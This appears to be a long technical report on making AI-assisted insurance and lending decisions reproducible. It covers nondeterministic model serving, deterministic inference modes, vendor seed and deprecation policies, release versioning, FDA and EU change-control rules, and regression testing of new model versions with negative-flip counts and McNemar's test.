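If each token has a 0.0005 probability of diverging between runs, a one-token answer diverges about once in 2,000 runs, a 300-token explanation about 14% of the time, and a 1,000-token report about 39% of the time. Microsoft warns in the documentation for its hosted models that requests allowing longer answers are generally less repeatable, even with a seed.

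In real text, the risk is concentrated at the few places where two tokens have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The other differences appeared later. Once two texts differ by a token, they tend to diverge further, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

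"New York City" is not an error here, and most such differences are harmless. How much they matter to the insurer depends partly on where the label appears in the text. If the model writes "Refer" first and then its reason, the label depends on one token, and only the reason is likely to vary much. If it reasons for 300 tokens and then decides, a change in any of those tokens could alter the argument and therefore the label. Xin and colleagues' results on maths problems suggest that the final answer changes far less often than the text, but it does sometimes change.

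### Scoring labels in one pass

An encoder that picks the highest-scoring label doesn't generate text, so numerical errors can't build up from one word to the next. Its label can change only if the top two scores differ by less than the numerical error. For the burst-pipe letter, the gap between "refer" and "pay" is 1.6 − 1.1 = 0.5. If rounding can shift that gap by at most 0.001, this letter gets the same label on any machine, and only letters with a gap below 0.001 could get a different one.

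Cut-offs create more of these borderline cases. If the cut-off is 0.9 and a letter scores 0.90002 for "pay" on one machine and 0.89998 on another, the insurer pays the claim when it uses the first machine and sends it to an adjuster when it uses the second. The insurer can't eliminate such cases, but it can easily find them in the stored scores.

A generative model can work in almost the same way. The insurer sends the letter with its instructions, the network runs once, and a program picks the highest of the raw scores for the three tokens that stand for "pay", "refer" and "refuse". *L* is now 1, so errors cannot compound across tokens, and the label can change only in a near-tie, as with the encoder. The errors are probably somewhat larger, since generative models tend to be bigger, often run on 16-bit numbers and often share a server. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures the resulting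 drift directly, as the spread in a token's probability across batch sizes and chips. Still, most of the difference in stability between the two kinds of model disappears when both must answer in the same form.

Many of the strongest hosted models do not allow one-pass scoring, because they write hidden reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), customers cannot switch this reasoning off in Claude Opus 5.5. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models sitting an economics exam, mentions a test request to GPT-5.5 that returned a six-token answer and was billed for 29 tokens of reasoning. Even a one-word label from such a model follows a longer text that the customer may never see, so it carries that text's risk of varying between runs. One-pass scoring therefore suits a model that the insurer runs itself, or a hosted one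 that answers directly and returns its token probabilities.

### What deterministic serving costs

To remedy this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition for a request no longer depends on the batch. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the company improved one routine.

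The two most widely used free programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, soon added deterministic modes built on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's within weeks. Firms seem to use these modes mostly for debugging and verification, and rarely for ordinary work. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests this may be because a single request needing determinism forces its whole batch through the slower routines, which it reports cuts the server's output by 56%.

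Most of the work since then has tried to reduce that slowdown. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, checks it against a reproducible calculation and redoes any part that differs. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast standard routines but control the batch shape. Their server reads each prompt by itself, then pads the batch to a constant size with dummy entries while it generates text. They report 15 to 324% more output than with batch-invariant routines. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a similar approach that fixes the batch shape only for requests that need protection. Xin and colleagues found that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, so it is enough to stop the software from choosing among them by batch size. Their version took 4 to 17% longer per token than standard serving, while the built-in deterministic modes took from 67% longer to ten times as long.

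By November 2026, a firm that runs its own model could generate repeatable text with modest overhead. An insurer that scores labels in one pass may not need any of these systems, because the server only reads the prompt. The insurer could instead process each letter by itself, on the same machine and software, with caching turned off.

Deterministic serving modes guarantee less than their name implies. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call serving deterministic only if, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator always give raw scores that match to the last bit, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang against this definition. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the four configurations matched every time. With a Gemma model half that size, all four failed in every category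 of test, from changed batches to reused computation. A mismatch in the last bits often leaves the text unchanged, but a firm that relies on such a mode has to test it with its own model. Qin and colleagues also built a server with a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition, subject to stated assumptions about the chip's software. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons but ran more slowly than standard serving.

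None of the guarantees holds if the hardware changes. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover different chips, software versions or numerical formats, and Xin and colleagues' outputs match only within one deployment and one set of tuned values. To replay a decision, the insurer would have to add those values to its record and keep the same machine or an identical one.

### What the hosted services promise

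Customers of hosted models get much weaker assurances. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a "best effort". It returns a fingerprint of the server configuration with each answer and says outputs "will mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. One developer complains in the forum post *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API* that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting. Microsoft says some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, goes further, saying the same seed will produce the same tokens, but adds that model updates may invalidate it.

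Anthropic warns in *Method*, a reference page for programmers, that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero. In August 2026 it removed temperature and two related settings from its Python library. According to its notes for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, requests that use those settings can fail with an error.

A model may return a normal answer even when a request contains a setting it does not support. *Wrong and More Confident* reports that this happened when GPT-5.5 was sent a temperature of 1.5, which that family of models does not support. A setting may also have little effect until another is set. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost identically on every run at temperature 0.7 until the researchers also limited which tokens could be drawn. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that the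 logs from his earlier work on financial agents gave the temperature for the Claude runs as zero, although his program had never sent that setting to Anthropic. An insurer's record of "temperature 0" may therefore show only the intended setting, so the insurer ought to store the request as sent.

### IBM's comparison of five models

In November 2025 two IBM employees published the study that people most often cite for the claim that small models are repeatable and large ones are not. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, gave five models three tasks from finance:

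- answering questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using passages that a search program retrieved
- writing a short message to a client in a fixed format, with a set disclaimer
- turning a question in English into SQL, the language for querying databases, and running it on a small invented database

They ran each task at temperatures 0 and 0.2, 16 times per condition, which makes 480 runs. They fixed the seeds, sorted the retrieved passages by a fixed rule and counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched. At temperature zero the shares of identical outputs were:

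| Model | Parameters (billions) | Where it ran | Annual reports | Client message | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | local computer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 | 8 | IBM's cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | IBM's cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | over 40 | IBM's cloud | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | IBM's cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

GPT-OSS's 12.5% is two runs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 36.0%. The interval for a perfect score is 80.6 to 100%, so even the best models might vary once in every five or six runs. At temperature 0.2, outputs for the annual reports became much less stable. Qwen fell to 56% and Granite to 88%, but four of the five models still wrote identical SQL. This fits the arithmetic above, since a short query in a strict format has few places where outputs can diverge.

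Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that larger models are inherently less repeatable. They recommended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks and labelled the 120-billion size "non-compliant". The difference between GPT-OSS and the small models is far too large to be chance, but that doesn't show that size caused it.

Only one model represents the top size, and it is an odd choice. GPT-OSS-120B sends each token through a small part of its network, so only 5.1 to 5.5 billion of its parameters are active for each token, according to *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026). By that count it is smaller than Qwen2.5. OpenAI also ships most of the model's parameters rounded to about four bits each. Either feature might magnify small numerical errors, for example when a tiny change sends a token to a different part of the network. The model also writes out reasoning before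 it answers, which gives its outputs more tokens in which to diverge.

The results at the two temperatures are also strange. GPT-OSS scored 12.5% on the annual reports and the client message at both settings, and did better on SQL at 0.2 (31%) than at zero. The study cannot rule out that the server ignored the temperature setting, which would produce results much like these. Others have since found this problem with different models.

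Hosting also differed, with Qwen running on a local computer and the other four models on IBM's cloud. Granite's outputs were perfectly consistent on that cloud, so cloud hosting does not by itself cause inconsistency, but the study does not show whether the four had the same chips, software, numerical format and traffic.

Better-controlled tests suggest that larger size isn't what makes a model's outputs vary. Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from a 235-billion-parameter model in all 1,000 runs by changing only the arithmetic routines, and Zhao and colleagues got identical outputs from models at least as large. Xin and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the same kind of chip and software, and found that load changed the smaller model's text more often. Small models aren't always consistent either. *The Non-Determinism of Small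 LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency when they answered the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly, though random draws may explain part of that. In contrast, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time and an 8-billion-parameter Llama under a tenth, but those two models differ in many ways besides size.

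In his later *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian ran the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS on a local computer at temperature zero, eight times per case. All eight decisions agreed in 86% of the cases on one task and 84% on the other, compared with 100% and 94% for Qwen2.5. The smaller GPT-OSS model thus varied too, which suggests that the model family or the software that runs it matters more than having 120 billion parameters. He is now more cautious, and says that model family, prompts, software and vendor settings varied together, so his comparisons cannot separate their effects.

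IBM also sells Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores, and the cloud service that ran it. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though the other model with a perfect score came from Alibaba, a competitor.

For a regulated firm, the study's biggest limitation is that it compared wording. Its methods section lists a "decision flip rate", how often a yes-or-no outcome changed, but the paper reports no results for it. Wording and decisions can vary by very different amounts, as the maths problems showed. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives another example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 produced six versions of the same program in 50 runs at temperature zero, and every version kept the same set of tests intact. A model that phrases its reason six ways but always returns "refer" is stable enough if the insurer acts only on the label. But if the insurer mails the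 reason to the policyholder, two people with the same dripping joint could receive different explanations, and the insurer would have to defend both.

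## Versions and change control

To rerun the burst-pipe claim years later, the insurer has to know exactly which system processed it. Most people would recognise a retrained encoder as a new system, but updating the program that reads PDFs or lowering a cut-off can alter just as many outcomes, and the employee who does it may not think of it as a change to the model.

### What a version number has to cover

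At least ten parts can change the result. The first five matter for the encoder, and a generative system adds the other five.

| Part | How a change can alter a decision |
|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Retraining on newer claims moves all three scores |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text and gives each token a number) | If a new file gives the number for "dripping" to "cabinet", the network receives a different letter |
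| Preprocessing | A new PDF reader puts the second column first, so the 512-token limit cuts off a different passage |
| Label order and cut-offs | With a "pay" cut-off of 0.30, the insurer would pay the burst-pipe claim, which scored 0.35 |
| Libraries (ready-made code the system relies on) and chips | Rounding shifts the fourth decimal place, or an upgrade changes a default setting |
| Prompt | An instruction to be friendlier makes the model begin with a greeting instead of the label |
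| Retrieval index (the searchable store of documents) | A new manual pushes the slow-leak exclusion out of the top results |
| Tools | The policy lookup starts returning "active, payment late" |
| Hosted model and its interface | The vendor puts a new model behind the old name, or drops a setting |
| Label finder and retry rule | The finder takes "Pay, subject to an adjuster's visit" to mean "pay" |

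If each part had two versions in circulation, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible systems, and a test would cover one of them. The usual remedy is to number the whole set. The insurer writes a list of parts with their hashes, calls it a release, and lets nothing run that is not on the list:

```
Release 14                         in force since 2026-01-15
  claims-encoder 4.1               b90a...
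  tokenizer                        3fd2...
  text-extract 2.3                 c417...   keeps first 512 tokens
  label order                      02f6...   pay, refer, refuse
  cut-offs                         pay 0.90, refuse 0.95
  libraries and chip type          e88b...
```

The retrieval index is the hardest part to freeze because it grows. Search programs often use a separate encoder to turn each passage into numbers, then look for passages whose numbers are similar to the letter's. Replacing the encoder reorders the results even if the documents stay the same, and adding one page to the adjusters' manual can reorder them too. To repeat a search from March, an insurer therefore needs a copy of the index as it was at the time and the program that searched it.

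### One change from request to rollback

In an invented example, an adjuster notices in April that the insurer paid a claim without a visit, although the last paragraph of the claim letter mentioned a leak that had gone on "for months". The letter was 640 tokens long, and the preprocessing program had cut off the end. The adjuster files a change request, and an engineer proposes keeping the first 256 and last 256 tokens of every long letter.

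Somebody then has to assess what the change could affect. Only the preprocessing program differs, and 81% of letters fit within 512 tokens, so their scores should not change. If they do, the engineer has broken something else. The other 19% are riskier, because the insurer trained the encoder on the openings of letters and has never tested it on endings.

The team reruns 2,000 closed claims through both releases. The 1,620 claims with short letters get the same score from both. Of the 380 with long letters, 44 get a different outcome, and experienced adjusters prefer the new outcome in 33 of those and the old one in 11.

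Someone who did not write the change has to approve it, in this case the head of claims. She reads the 11 letters and finds that release 15 would pay several claims that release 14 had referred. She agrees to the change on the condition that long letters need a score of 0.95 for payment. That condition changes a cut-off, so the team has to rerun the test before she signs.

Release 15 first runs alongside release 14 for a week, scoring live letters without affecting them, and then takes over. Two weeks later a broker complains. His firm's letters end with a 300-token confidentiality notice, so the new program has been discarding the middle of each story and giving the encoder the notice instead. The team didn't catch this during the trial week because he sent no letters then. Because the team kept every file, it switches back to release 14 the same afternoon.

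The rollback restores the old system but does not change the decisions made in the past two weeks. Release 15 had handled 1,240 letters. The team knows from the assessment that only the 236 long ones could have been decided differently, and that software alone had paid or refused the claims in 61 of those. Adjusters reopen those 61 first. They could not have identified these letters if the records had listed only the encoder's version, because claims-encoder 4.1 was running throughout.

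Even a small edit to a prompt should go through change control. Europe's draft *Annex 22* would likewise require drug makers to put a tested model under change control before using it.

### When somebody else owns the model

An insurer that rents a generative model can control its own prompt, index and cut-offs this way, but the vendor decides when the model changes. Vendors often offer a model under two names. A dated name, such as "vendor-model-2026-02-10", refers to a snapshot, a version whose parameters the vendor promises not to change. An undated name, such as "vendor-model-latest", refers to whichever snapshot the vendor currently prefers, so the model behind it can change.

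*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as random guessing. The share of programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of ability, and that the code inside the marks was often fine. The objection is fair, but a similar formatting change would still break an insurer's system that expects the first word of the output to be "Refer".

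Both models are long out of date. Later evidence concerns services that change while keeping the same name. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compared the outputs of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with outputs from the parameters Meta had published, and found that 11 differed detectably. The test can't tell whether a host rounded the parameters to save money or altered them in some other way. In August and September 2025, three faults on Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers. By the company's account, one of them sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server in the worst hour, when an insurer's log would still have shown the correct model name.

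Snapshots also disappear. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, after which requests to it fail. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews. These are some recent cases, with lifetimes counted from the date in each snapshot's name:

| Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown | Lifetime |
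|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an August 2026 list, gives the date for the oldest of them. GPT-4.1 got three months' notice, half of what OpenAI promises for generally available models. The policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but the list gives no reason for the shorter notice.

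People can question decisions for much longer than lenders may be able to replay them. A US lender must keep its records for 25 months, but an applicant who alleges discrimination has five years to sue. Under Article 18 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A lender that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help refuse an applicant on 29 November 2026 could have replayed that decision for about a day.

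Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' parameters for the long term and hopes to make old models available again at some point. Unlike deletion, this keeps a replay possible, but customers cannot plan on it. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity, on negotiated terms, to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

The same model can have different end dates on different clouds. Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own dates for Anthropic's models. Microsoft warned in 2025 that some models on its cloud go straight to retirement without a deprecation period. DigitalOcean, a smaller host, gives 14 days' notice. Some hosts replace the model automatically. Intertwine Systems' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, which tracks vendors' notices, lists automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on Microsoft's cloud from 9 March 2026. For an auditor, an automatic upgrade is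 arguably worse than a shutdown, because staff notice failed requests within minutes, but an upgraded deployment keeps returning answers and the insurer's log may still show the old name.

Choosing the successor takes up much of the notice period, and the vendor's recommendation can change during that time. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, so a firm that had spent the autumn testing GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide whether to start over.

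Vendors also withdraw features that surround the model. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts, which customers kept on its servers and called by reference, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and told customers to move the text into their own programs. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface rejects the temperature setting even for older models, so a lender with a perfect record of an old request that used the setting could get an error when resending it, even though the model still runs.

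Here too, the problem comes from renting a model, whatever its type. In October 2025, OpenAI withdrew its text-moderation models on six months' notice, as it does with chat models, although they were classifiers that only scored text for a fixed set of harmful categories. A firm that downloads a generative model's parameters can keep running it for as long as it has a suitable computer. Encoders have a mostly practical advantage here, because they are small enough that firms can easily afford to store and run their own, whereas the strongest generative models are available only for rent.

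### Approval in advance for medical devices

Unlike the renter, a medical device maker controls its model, but under US law it may need the FDA's permission before it ships an improved one. The maker of radiology software that could learn from every new hospital would then have to leave the software as approved or go back to the regulator for each update.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future updates when it first applies. If the agency authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can release those updates without another submission. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced a version from the previous December. It asks for three things, which the law firm Knobbe Martens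 summarises as follows:

- a description of the modifications, including which characteristics and which aspects of performance they will affect
- a modification protocol, with the methods for testing and installing each update and acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an impact assessment, covering the benefits and risks of the updates and how the maker will limit the risks

The maker of a bedside monitor that warns nurses when a patient's heart is failing might plan to retrain its model every year on data from more hospitals to cut false alarms. The protocol could require each new version to catch at least 95% of real emergencies in a test set from hospitals not used in training, and to raise fewer false alarms than the version on sale. The maker could ship a version that met both requirements, but not one that caught only 94% of emergencies, even if it raised fewer false alarms. The plan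 would not cover adding stroke prediction, because updates must stay within the device's intended use, as Healthcare Dive explains. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that updates may be automatic or manual, and may go to every device or only to some sites. If sites get different versions, a hospital's records have to show which one it was running.

The best-known early example of a predetermined change control plan is the one for Caption Guidance, software that coaches people without specialist training through an ultrasound scan of the heart. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020 and cited the maker's use of a change control plan in the agency's 2021 plan for AI in medical software. According to Healthcare Dive, makers have since had such plans authorised through all three of the FDA's main approval routes.

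With a plan, the regulator assesses an update before it exists, judging the test it must pass instead of the result. This works only if the maker can set a good test in advance and decides what changes. When a device is built on a rented model, the vendor controls changes to the model. The device maker could try to write "replace the underlying model when the vendor retires it" into the plan, but the FDA wants plans to be specific, which is hard when the vendor has not released the replacement. Without a plan, the maker would probably need a new submission. The FDA aims to decide most routine submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. If the vendor gave 60 days' notice and the FDA used its full 90 days, patients would be without the device for at least a month.

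### What the standards ask for

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software life cycles, is the common standard closest to the claims team's procedure. It requires the maker to identify every item in a software version, change items only in response to an approved request, analyse whether each change affects safety, and repeat any tests the change has invalidated. It classes components that the maker did not develop for the device as "software of unknown provenance". For each one, the maker must record a title, a manufacturer and a unique designation, and consider the faults its developer has published. A hosted language model presumably falls into this category, in which case a dated snapshot would supply the unique designation but the label "latest" would not.

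ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews by which a firm governs its use of AI. It applies to organisations of any kind, and auditors can certify a firm against it. The firm must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, such as a vendor's silent update, and repeat its risk assessment when significant changes are proposed or occur. But the standard does not specify which parts of a system to freeze or which tests to run. A firm could probably be certified while using an undated model name, provided it had assessed the risk and could show how it watched for changes.

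Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a *substantial modification* needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a continuously learning system that the provider determined in advance and documented, much like the FDA's plan.

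Under this definition, moving a credit system built on a rented model from one snapshot to the next doesn't change its purpose, so the move is a substantial modification only if it was unplanned and affects compliance, for instance by lowering accuracy or weakening human oversight. The provider can't know whether it affects compliance without testing the two snapshots against each other. Under Article 25, a lender that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Rewriting the system's prompt might count as such a modification if the seller had not allowed for it.

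Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system that includes procedures for managing modifications. CEN and CENELEC have been writing a standard, prEN 18286, to spell out what that involves, and released a draft for public comment in October 2025. They chose to write a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, while Article 17 concerns whether each product keeps meeting the law.

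### The US proposal on vendors

Banks rent many of their models, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration proposed new guidance on how banks should oversee the companies they rely on. It would replace guidance from 2023 that the agencies now consider too detailed. The agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal matters most for generative models, because the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which also deals with vendors' products, does not cover them.

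Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the proposal with the 2023 guidance. A bank would remain liable for what its vendors do when they carry out regulated activities for it. But the proposal drops the lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring vendors, which a bank could use as a prompt to ask for terms such as notice of changes. It also accepts that a newer vendor may not allow site visits or share everything a bank asks for, and that other factors can make up for this. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Like the 2023 guidance, the proposal is non-binding.

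The proposal concentrates on "higher-risk" relationships, those whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of law or, with material likelihood, serious financial harm to the bank. Retiring a model that helps decide loans fits this definition well enough, because it disrupts the service on a known date. An unannounced change to the model fits badly, because the service keeps running even though the reasons the bank sends to refused applicants may no longer be true. A bank that followed the definition literally could prepare carefully for a model's retirement and not check for unannounced changes.

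In May, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* presented four trade groups' recommendations for a lighter approach, following a roundtable that included AI vendors and former regulators. The groups argued, among other things, that vendors update AI models continuously, so validation at a single point in time suits them poorly. This is true of undated model names and of changes in the serving software, but much less true of dated snapshots, whose parameters stay fixed for a year or more, long enough to validate one and then its successor. The OCC's November framework for examiners partly accommodates the trade groups. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to a system's rate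 of change, its non-determinism and its reliance on continuously updated models. They may also reassess each use after a material change, which they can do only if they learn of the change.

The proposal does have one idea that suits rented models. It would recognise banks that join a consortium to manage vendor risk together, or that rely on work by auditors and standard-setting bodies. Hundreds of banks rent models from the same few vendors, and without a consortium each would have to run its own daily checks for silent changes. Members could instead run a shared set of test cases against every dated snapshot they use, which would cost each bank far less and would catch changes that a single small bank might never notice.

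## Testing a new version against the old one

Before switching to its new preprocessing program, the claims team reran 2,000 closed claims through both releases. This was a regression test, in which a firm reruns a fixed set of cases on each new version to find what has become worse. In ordinary software, a case that used to pass and now fails usually means a programmer has broken something. A retrained model can fail such a case without any programming error, because retraining nearly always turns some right answers wrong, even when it fixes more than it breaks. The insurer therefore has to decide what new errors it will accept in exchange for the improvement.

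### The test set and the pass marks

The insurer needs closed claims with correct answers it trusts. It can't just use the outcomes on file, because the test would then penalise a new model for correcting an old mistake. Instead, two experienced adjusters could label each letter separately, and a third could settle any disagreement.

The technical specification *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022) gives the basic rules for a fair comparison. The firm must test every model on the same data, keep that data out of training, and never use it to adjust a model's settings. Overlap between the training and test data can be hard to spot. In the specification's example, a program separates native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of one person are in both sets of data, the program can recognise the voice and score well without having learned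 anything about accents. The insurer has the same problem if a policyholder wrote two letters about one leak, and the first is in the training data and the second in the test data.

The surest protection is to keep the test letters where the engineers can't read them and give them only the scores. Even so, a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries 20 retrained encoders that are all exactly as good as the old one, the chance that at least one looks significantly better by luck is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰, if the results are independent). TS 4213 covers statistical corrections for this. Europe's draft rules for drug manufacturing, which a later section covers, also restrict who may handle test data.

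The insurer should write down the pass marks before anyone runs the test. Otherwise the people who spent three months on the new encoder will find reasons why its result is good enough. A gate, the list of conditions a version must meet before release, might look like this:

```
Gate for claims-encoder 4.2         signed 2026-06-01, before the test

1  Accuracy on 2,000 claims         at least 95%, and no lower than 4.1
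2  Wrongful refusals                no more than 4.1 made
3  Claims 4.1 got right and
   4.2 gets wrong                   at most 30
4  Accuracy in each listed group    at most 3 points below 4.1
5  Twenty claims behind past
   upheld complaints                all correct
```

The second condition is there because accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the others. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested language models on 1,000 online comments, 41 of them toxic. A program that labelled every comment harmless would have been 95.9% accurate, which is higher than any of the study's 20 combinations of model and prompt.

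The fourth condition catches losses that don't show in the total. Suppose 120 of the 2,000 letters are in Spanish, and the number classified correctly falls from 114 to 106, or from 95% to 88%. That lowers total accuracy by only 0.4 points, which gains on other letters can easily offset. The insurer has to choose its groups in advance, since anyone who looks at enough small groups afterwards will find one that got worse by chance.

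### Forty claims that used to be right

Claims-encoder 4.2 gets 96% of the test claims right, against 95% for version 4.1. The two models' answers compare as follows:

| | 4.2 right | 4.2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4.1 right** | 1,860 | 40 | 1,900 |
| **4.1 wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 1,920 | 80 | 2,000 |

The 40 claims in the top row that 4.2 gets wrong are negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The 60 below them on the left are positive flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips, here 40 / 2,000 = 2%. Some researchers divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 40 / 1,900 = 2.1%, so a firm has to state which rate its pass mark uses. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction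 for NLP* (2022) adds the negative flip impact, which is the negative flip rate divided by the new model's error rate. Here it is 2% / 4% = 50%, meaning half of the new encoder's mistakes are on claims its predecessor handled correctly.

The net gain is only 20 claims, so it could be luck. The standard check is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 1,900 claims on which the models are both right or both wrong, since those can't show which model is better. If the two were equally accurate, each of the remaining 100 claims would be as likely to favour one as the other, and about 50 would fall on each side. With *b* negative and *c* positive flips, the test statistic is

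χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 60)² / 100 = 4.0

Two equally accurate models would produce a value this large about 4.6% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.046), just under the customary 5% limit. A common variant of the test, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring to allow for small counts, gives 3.61 and *p* ≈ 0.057, just over the limit. Unless the insurer chose between the two versions beforehand, it could report the improvement as significant or not.

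The same gain with more flips would be much weaker evidence. With 200 negative and 220 positive flips, accuracy would still rise from 95% to 96%, but χ² would be 400 / 420 = 0.95 and *p* about 0.33. Comparing answers case by case is also more sensitive than comparing two totals. If the insurer treated 95% and 96% as scores on two unrelated sets of 2,000 letters, *p* would be about 0.13. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler et al.) builds on the same idea for language models and reports that comparing scores sample by sample can confirm accuracy losses as small as 0.3%.

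### Why the insurer may refuse the better model

McNemar's test counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost the insurer more than others. Suppose version 4.1 wrongly refused nine of the 2,000 claims, and version 4.2 corrects three of those refusals but adds eight new ones, for a total of 14. If all the other mistakes are needless referrals to an adjuster, those fall from 91 to 66. If each needless referral costs $200 for the adjuster's visit and each wrongful refusal costs $5,000 (reopening the file, handling the complaint, perhaps a penalty), the more accurate encoder saves $5,000 on visits but adds $25,000 in refusal costs.

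A regulated firm has other reasons to care about flips. Two neighbours with the same kind of leak may get opposite answers in May and July only because the model changed in June. Adjusters who have learned that 4.1 misreads letters about frozen pipes will check those letters, but they won't yet know to look for 4.2's new mistakes.

The insurer has to reject 4.2 under its own gate because it fails the second and third conditions. Rejecting it also does harm, because 60 policyholders in every 2,000 will keep getting wrong answers that the new encoder would have got right. The insurer could avoid many of these errors by running both encoders and sending a letter to an adjuster whenever they disagree. On the test set, adjusters would receive at least 100 letters, or 5%. If they decide those correctly, at most 40 mistakes remain. With a rented model, the insurer can run both encoders only until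 the vendor retires the old version.

### How often real updates cause flips

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, trained BERT, a standard encoder at the time, for several language tasks, then replaced it with other encoders trained for the same tasks. They counted negative flips, the cases that BERT got right and its replacement got wrong. The lowest rate in their main comparison was 1.98%, while accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average. When they replaced BERT with a larger version on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose by 0.35 points and 2.82% of cases were negative flips.

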